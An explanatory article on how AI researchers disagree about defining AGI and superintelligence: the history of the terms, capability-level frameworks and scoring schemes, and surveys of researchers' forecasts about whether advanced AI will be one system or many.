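# What advanced AI will be: how AI researchers disagree about AGI, superintelligence and coordinated agents

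## What are AI researchers disagreeing about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at about the human level. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI* that over the last decade AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

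Researchers disagree about what form advanced AI will take. Some expect a single system roughly as capable as a person, some expect systems more capable than any group of people, and others expect many AI agents that together do what none of them could do alone. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AGI. "Broad" and "human level" can each mean several things, so two researchers can watch the same system work and disagree about whether it is AGI.

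### The basic terms

Most of the systems in this dispute have a *model* at their core. A model is a program that developers train rather than write rule by rule. An automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples it receives. A *large language model* (LLM) learns mainly from text, and its basic training task is to predict the next word of a passage. The journalist George Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a program cannot do this well without picking up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. As a result, people can ask one LLM for many things that nobody specifically trained it to do.

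A model by itself takes an input, produces an output and stops. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Given a bug report, for example, an agent might open the code, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. It can do this because of its *harness*, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes harnesses that range from simple prompting procedures to systems that let the model search documents, run code and pass parts of the job to sub-agents.

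A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. It isn't always obvious whether a score reflects the model alone or also its *harness*, the tools and software around it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and a test of the model alone would reveal little about how the product performs in use. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

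### Where the names came from

The idea of machines more intelligent than humans is older than the term AGI. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers first building a machine with no more potential than a small lizard. With far more money, they could build one that matched a human baby, and with slightly more, one that matched a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively as a result, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

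Three years later, Good (1965) named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". "Superintelligence" later replaced "ultraintelligent machine" as the usual term, and Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

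The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in the same year, in Mark Gubrud's paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud feared that automated weapons production would make confrontations between equal powers unstable. The paper defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military work. Such systems had to be able to run a factory, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle, but did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

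All three of today's visions appear within a few lines of that definition. Gubrud reasoned that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, since it would not tire and would have direct access to databases and fast processors. Manufacturers could also copy it without educating each copy for twenty years. He wrote, "Armies of them can be networked and harnessed to large, complex problems."

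The paper had no part in the term's later spread. In the 1990s AI was in one of its periodic slumps, and if you talked of building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase", the researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial. According to his account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term only some years later.

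The obvious alternative to "artificial general intelligence" was "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was an odd name for a computer that plays chess very well, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But Goertzel conceded that the word was problematic, because every real intelligence is better at some kinds of problem than others.

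*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) opens with a complaint from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Another researcher, Pei Wang, helped build a community around artificial general intelligence. In 2006 Wang, Goertzel, Phil Goetz and Bruce Klein organised under the name Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, according to web3.lu (2013).

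The founding definitions of AGI already differ enough that a machine could meet either one and fail the other. Gubrud's definition compares the machine with the human brain and requires that it can take over human work. The 2007 book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created. It does not mention the human level.

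### Generality, level and autonomy

Much of the confusion since then comes from treating three properties as one. *Generality* is the breadth of tasks a system can do, *level* is how well it does them, and *autonomy* is how far it works without a person directing it. The Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats each property separately, with its own levels.

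A system's level of performance is separate from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and making it faster would raise its performance without making it more general. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) add the example of the search engine, which has beaten every human at recalling facts for at least a decade without anybody calling it AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on the Morris scale. Musser, by contrast, describes the first large language models as barely articulate, yet general.

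Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues recognize only two levels of generality, narrow and general. Their own scheme has five, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two schemes and notes that the ability to act in the physical world makes a system more general, though neither scheme requires it for generality.

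Comparing an AI's level of ability with a human's is imprecise, because the human could be the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. Fletcher and Khan point out that the companies' definitions leave this open. Google's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft's is much broader and requires AI to match human performance at all tasks. A system's level can also vary from task to task. Current models have a *jagged profile*, a mix of superhuman and poor abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start, because today's models already are but lack generality.

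Autonomy is the easiest of the three to overlook. An LLM can give expert answers while a person chooses every question and checks every reply. The same model in a different harness may work alone for hours, with no change in what it knows. Some definitions of AGI require autonomy, including the 2007 book's and the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by performance on cognitive tasks and leave autonomy out, so a system that did everything well but only under instruction might count as AGI by their definition but not by OpenAI's.

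In everyday use, people often don't distinguish between the properties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" nowadays really mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether the machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University website, uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as two names for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities. People who use the words that way will think AGI is further off than people who only require generality.

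### Three visions of advanced AI

The most familiar vision of advanced AI is a single system with human-level general intelligence. Morris and colleagues work from this vision, as do Burnell and colleagues, who propose testing a system across the range of human cognitive abilities and comparing its results with those of a sample of adults. OpenAI's and Google's definitions of AGI also fit this vision. Tomašev and colleagues say most AI safety research also assumes that a single, monolithic AGI will eventually emerge from a particular institution.

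The pioneers of the AGI movement fully expected AGI to become ASI, because they saw no reason for intelligence to peak at the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel says. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and the theorist Marcus Hutter, have written the fullest recent analysis of this expectation. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, but they make no firm forecast of when ASI might come or whether progress will stall first.

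Tomašev and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, set out the third vision, in which general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this *patchwork AGI* and compare it with a modern research institution, which can take on problems across disciplines that no single polymath could solve. Their argument is partly economic. A top model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and somebody then has to route the work among them. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that many task-bounded AI services were a likelier route to superintelligent capability than one monolithic agent. Tomašev and colleagues say only that AGI *may* arrive this way, and that safety researchers have given the possibility far too little attention.

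These three groups overlap. Legg co-wrote the Morris, Burnell and Genewein papers. Matija Franklin co-wrote both *Distributional AGI Safety* and *From AGI to ASI*. *From AGI to ASI* lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. A researcher can believe both that a patchwork will reach the human level first and that something far beyond that level will follow.

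### What form, and what bar?

The dispute can be split into two questions. The first is about form, meaning whether the general ability will belong to a single system or to a network of agents. The second is about the *criterion*, the condition a system must meet to count as AGI under a given definition. An answer to one does not determine the answer to the other.

People who have the same kind of system in mind can set very different standards for it. Agüera y Arcas, Goertzel and Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, all told Musser what they think of large language models. Agüera y Arcas said, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact, would have read far less than a person has, and would learn and reason much better. Goertzel has been using Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, and finds that it only does things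 he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. They are applying different tests, so they could all be right about what the models can do.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several definitions of AGI to the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is true under a definition based on performance, but false under definitions based on levels of capability, a psychologist's profile of human abilities, or efficiency in learning new skills. Under an economic definition, it can't be decided without evidence that AI is replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve little weight now. The paper is more reliable on the broader point that these definitions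 measure different quantities, and that a more capable model will not by itself settle which quantity matters.

Researchers can agree on what counts as AGI and still disagree about what form it will take. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Someone who expects one giant model to get there could accept that definition and still disagree with them about where to look for AGI. The developer of a single model can test it before release, but a network that nobody designed as a whole might become AGI without a clear moment of arrival, and perhaps without anyone recognising it at first.

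One difficulty with the question of form is deciding what counts as a single AI. A commercial AI product may already call on other AI systems to produce one answer. Genewein and colleagues allow that one ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they set the threshold for ASI above the performance of large groups of human experts partly to avoid saying where an individual ends and a collective begins. Good wrote in 1962 that once machines exchange information closely enough, whether to count them as one or as several becomes "a matter of definition". The patchwork hypothesis still makes a claim that researchers can check, which is that no member of the network is generally intelligent by itself. They can test the most capable agent alone, and if it passes, that agent is itself an AGI and the others are its assistants.

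## How divided are researchers when they are surveyed?

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask when human-level AI will arrive, and sometimes whether today's methods can produce it. Very few ask what should count as AGI, or whether it will be one system or many. The evidence on those two questions is mostly indirect, but it is still useful because changes in a survey's wording have moved forecasts by decades.

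### Can current methods produce AGI?

The best-known recent result comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. The association surveyed its community, and 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to the think tank Brookings. Scaling up means, roughly, training larger models on more data with more computing power.

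That 76% may be based on fewer than 475 answers. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body). The report warns of self-selection in the embodied AI answers, and the AGI answers could have the same problem. The sample also leans heavily towards universities, with 67% of respondents giving academia as their main affiliation and 19% giving corporate research. About a fifth were students.

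A bigger problem is that respondents have to decide what "AGI" and "current approach" mean before they can answer. Someone who thinks AGI needs a body could answer "unlikely" while expecting language models to do all office work. The same answer could come from someone who expects AGI within a few years but counts a model plus its harness as a new approach. Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents had demanding requirements in mind. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, the older style of AI that uses explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the embodied AI questions, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.

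Van der Weij also notes that 77% of respondents to the same survey put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023. The journal version appeared two years later, so the forecasts are older than its publication date suggests. The 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year.

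The survey had two versions of its question about human-level AI. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, respondents were instructed to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

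Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each version. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for the version about every task, which 1,714 people answered, and in 2116 for the version about every occupation, which 774 people answered.

The two answers seem inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can also do every job, including a surgeon's or a truck driver's. Reaching the first milestone therefore seems to mean reaching the second, which must then be at least as likely by any given date. Yet the combined forecast puts the second milestone 69 years after the first.

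The gap also appeared in earlier surveys, at 104 years in 2022 and 75 years in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, put full automation 122 years away. Differences between the people who answered the two versions are unlikely to explain the gap, since the survey often gave variants of a question to random subsets of respondents.

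Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That should make its date earlier, but it would explain most of the 69-year gap only if respondents thought a serious disruption quite likely. The other difference is that, before the main question, people who got the occupations version had to make forecasts for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had just been thinking about the hardest cases.

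"Every task" includes those hardest cases, but nothing in the question prompted respondents to think of them. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suspected that respondents weren't thinking very hard.

Another possible explanation is that people read "automation" as something that happens in the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This contradicts the wording of the survey question. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers checked and revised it. If professional reviewers missed this misreading, some of the 774 respondents may well have made it too.

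Whichever explanation is right, people's forecasts depend on more than a definition's literal content. Readers probably take "all tasks" to mean something like "the tasks I can think of", while "all jobs" makes them picture a world with no human surgeons. Two researchers could therefore accept the same definition of AGI and still be forecasting different events. Comparing dates from two surveys also requires comparing their questions first. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier, which made news, but the choice between "task" and "occupation" made five times as much difference.

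The form of the question affects the answers even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For every task, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

### An older survey with a lower bar

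*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, though the results can look new because a preprint went online only in 2025. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it would associate the questionnaire with one group of researchers, and "human-level" because people resist it. They asked about a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human" would. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later regretted leaving "most" undefined, since it could mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in.

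Of the 549 people invited from four groups, 170 replied. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040. But 65% of the people invited from two AGI conferences replied, compared with 29% of the 100 most-cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek AI association, so 72 of the 170 responses came from the AGI conferences. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 respondents from the most-cited group were leading experts, and that AGI researchers may be predisposed to expect early success.

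The breakdown by group partly bears out the objection. The median date was 2040 for the AGI conferences and 2050 for the most-cited authors, a modest difference. The groups differed much more on superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of human-level machines. The median answer was 90% at the AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors. So the expectation that AGI will soon lead to superintelligence was strongest among people who had organised themselves around AGI, but it is not confined to them. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, about AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the median answer was 10% within two years of human-level AI and 60% within thirty.

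### Panels from 2026

In 2026, two groups of forecasters gave dates, each using a precise definition. One was LEAP, a panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. In the April and May 2026 round, the median forecast was 2050.

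The other group consisted of leaders in AI safety who answered a survey in February 2026, before a summit on existential risk. The survey defined AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

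| Survey | When people answered | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Over 90% of 2025 job roles, better and more cheaply than workers | 2033 |
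| LEAP panel, as reported by Lee | April–May 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks, better than the top 10% of experts, at up to five times the cost | 2050 |

In the two 2026 results, the safety leaders' date is 17 years earlier than LEAP's, a gap that is hard to explain by definitions alone. LEAP's definition requires higher quality, but it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person. The safety leaders' definition includes builders, barbers and waiters. One safety leader commented that robots would be the limiting factor, and that the answer would have been one to three years earlier for computer jobs only.

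The likelier explanation is who answered the survey. People who think AGI is far off are less likely to make a career of protecting the world from it, so a summit on existential risk will attract people who expect it soon. Sarma and colleagues take a similar view of the wider debate. They find that different definitions cause much of the apparent disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

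### Do surveys ask about definitions, or about one system or many?

In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future came close to asking experts about the criterion for AGI when it asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. The 231 who answered split almost evenly. Respondents could say no because they expected AI to fall short or because they expected scientists to keep arguing whatever AI could do, and the question doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

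In *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, Wood asks people directly whether they accept a minimal definition of AGI or would prefer another. But the question is part of an open online questionnaire that people can revisit after reading more, so it's better suited to collecting arguments than to measuring how common each view is.

The most direct evidence on whether researchers expect one advanced AI or many is Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton or Will There Be Many AGI Agents?*, an undated set of interviews with 32 AI researchers with PhDs. It asked whether AI would unite or fragment as it develops past human intelligence. About 58% said it would fragment, 21% said it would unite, and 21% said neither or both. These percentages fit 24 answers (14, 5 and 5) but not 32, so probably only about 24 people answered this question. With so few answers, replacing a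 few interviewees could have removed the majority.

The most common argument for fragmentation was that competition would keep AI systems apart. The sociologist James Hughes thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with one from Google or Russia. The economist Robin Hanson argued that coordination is very hard and that civilisation is learning it too slowly. Others doubted that general intelligence would be worth building when specialised programs do each job better. On the other side, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expected everyone to converge on the best algorithms and shared data, and Eyal Amir expected a winner-takes-all market for data.

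Emerj's question was more about who will hold power than about where general ability will be, so these answers don't neatly match the choice between a single AGI and a patchwork. Emerj classed both a world of rival general intelligences and a world of separate specialists as "fragmented", though these are very different outcomes. It classed a world where one intelligence orchestrates many other AIs as "united", but that could also describe a patchwork with a central organiser.

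The large surveys don't ask directly what form advanced AI will take, but their definitions affect which forms count. Müller and Bostrom asked about *one* machine intelligence that can do most professions. Grace and colleagues asked about "machines", in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs that together covered every task would meet their condition even if none of them were general. The safety leaders' survey explicitly allowed a "collection of systems", so a respondent who expects one giant model and a respondent who expects a patchwork of systems could both have answered 2033. The closest Müller and Bostrom came to asking about form was to ask which research approaches on a list might contribute most to human-level AI. Swarm intelligence, the study of simple units that act together, got 13.6%, against 47.9% for cognitive science. That result is about methods rather than form, and it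 predates agents built on language models.

### Who is missing, and what surveys cannot show

Company researchers are the most obvious gap. They made up under a fifth of the AAAI sample, and a survey of published authors leaves out anyone whose employer keeps their work secret. This probably biases the results. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University says in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) that researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies trying to make them work. So the 76% may partly reflect who stayed in academia. A survey covered by Tech Brew (2025) raises the opposite concern, that a few powerful people drown out a wide range of views among researchers.

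Survey results also depend on where the respondents come from. North America, Asia and Europe account for 92% of the AAAI respondents, and very few are from Africa or Latin America. Grace and colleagues found in all three of their surveys that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so a different mix of countries would have produced a different headline date.

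Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little progress. Superforecasters did worse, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason not to rely heavily on the late dates or on the academic majority against scaling, although people who forecast 18 months accurately could still be wrong about AGI.

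Todd could score those forecasts because they were about things that either happened or didn't, but a preference for one definition of AGI over another can't be scored that way. If 90% of researchers chose the same definition, their forecasts would be easier to compare, but someone would still have to argue that the definition identifies the ability that matters.

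## Can AGI be defined by comparison with human abilities?

Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence, so most definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person. To turn that comparison into a test, researchers have to choose which people to compare the machine with, which abilities to test and how to combine the results. Groups at Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, have made detailed attempts, and they differ on all three choices.

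### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and then proposed a grid instead of another definition. Its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Its rows are levels of performance, most of them based on percentiles of "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the skill in question.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
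|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
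| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

The grid rests on six principles. A definition should be about what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. It should cover both generality and performance. It should include cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. A system should qualify by showing an ability, even if legal or social obstacles prevent its use. The test tasks should be ones that people value, including those that are hard to score automatically. A definition should also describe stages along a path instead of a single end point.

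Rival definitions of AGI fit different levels. The view that language models are already AGI fits the Emerging level, while the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Virtuoso. Morris and colleagues thought Competent was probably the best match for many of the other definitions. A later version of the paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, renames Virtuoso "Exceptional".

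In September 2023 they judged the leading chatbots competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding, but only emerging at most, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still put AI at that level.

These placements are estimates because no benchmark exists to confirm them. Morris and colleagues chose not to build one, and they left open which tasks it should include and how many a system must pass. They would accept a system that passes "the majority" of the tasks at a given level, but a few lines later they expect the requirement to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. For a model with uneven abilities, whether the threshold is 51% or 95% could easily determine whether it counts as a Competent AGI.

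### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a single threshold for AGI, which a system reaches when it at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

Hendrycks and colleagues based their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. General intelligence is at the top of the hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The AGI test adapts the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

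| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, finding rules, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
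| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
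| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total is the sum of the ten domain scores. For GPT-4 it is 8 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 27. Each domain score is also the sum of the scores for its parts. Mathematics has five parts worth two points each, and GPT-4 earned two points for arithmetic, one for algebra, one for probability and none for geometry or calculus.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Of those, 10 came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do, and 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Long-term memory and speed contributed nothing to the gain. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, so further advances in mathematics cannot raise a model's score. That is reasonable for a test of whether AI has reached the human level, but it means models can become far more capable without scoring higher.

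In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they do not appear to have published scores for any 2026 models. The 57% is the score of GPT-5, a 2025 model, so it does not show how close AI is to AGI today.

The definition is a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can produce a new score. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the test, which Hendrycks and colleagues say companies sometimes do. But graders have to use judgement, so two graders may give the same model different totals.

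The zero for long-term memory is the most striking result and the most open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot remember yesterday's work can reread a very long record of it, and a model with unreliable recall can search the web. They consider these workarounds inefficient, brittle and no substitute for a memory that learns from experience.

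Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in DeepMind's 2026 framework. They would judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. A model whose harness saves notes to a file could do well on long-term memory under DeepMind's framework and get no points under the other. But Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a memory test becomes a search test if the system looks up a historical event online, so they want human participants to have the same tools.

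### Why the way of averaging matters

Adding up the domain scores lets a strength in one domain offset a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and would then be like a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the type of average instead. For five subscores of 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 80. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, is 0 because one subscore is 0. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which raises the geometric mean in this example to about 6.

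Both means belong to one family, the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the *s* values are the subscores, *n* is how many there are, and *p* controls how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low subscores even more. If *p* keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest subscore. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

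Fourati started from an older total of 58% for GPT-5. On the same subscores, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% and its combined score is 24%, so it no longer seems more than halfway to AGI. GPT-4's combined score is 7%.

These lower figures depend heavily on the number that replaces zero. If Fourati had used 1% of full marks instead of one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%. It is hard to say which value is right, since no test of long-term memory can distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small improvements from zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for long-term memory and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

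Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to the 24% than to the 58%. This is weak support, because a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given different scores with no change in how balanced GPT-5's abilities are.

Another option is to set a minimum for each ability instead of averaging them. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires a system's worst result in each family of abilities to pass a threshold. Burnell and colleagues also keep their ten "faculties" separate, and say that a system below the human median in any of them is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. So far they have illustrated their method only with hypothetical systems.

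Requiring a minimum level of every ability rules out the amnesiac with a score of 90%, but it also rules out most people. Half of the comparison group is below the median on each faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real number is higher, but such a person would still be unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues concede something similar about their own scale, where 100% represents a person who has mastered every area tested, not just someone with a degree.

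### Is there one general factor behind AI scores?

The choice of weights would matter less if AI abilities rose and fell together. Psychologists have found this pattern in humans since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it. In a typical set of human tests, a single factor accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores.

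In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers. The data covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five of the main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the differences in these models' scores, much more than in humans.

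Part of the reason is that the models come from different years. If a group ranging from five-year-olds to adults took reading and arithmetic tests, their scores on the two would match closely because both skills improve with age, even if the skills had little else in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the difference in years inflates the AI result, and adds that models learn from overlapping data and that companies aim for high scores on known benchmarks.

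Krakauer then grouped the models into four periods by release date and used four of the benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. A second factor seemed to emerge, separating skill at long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall.

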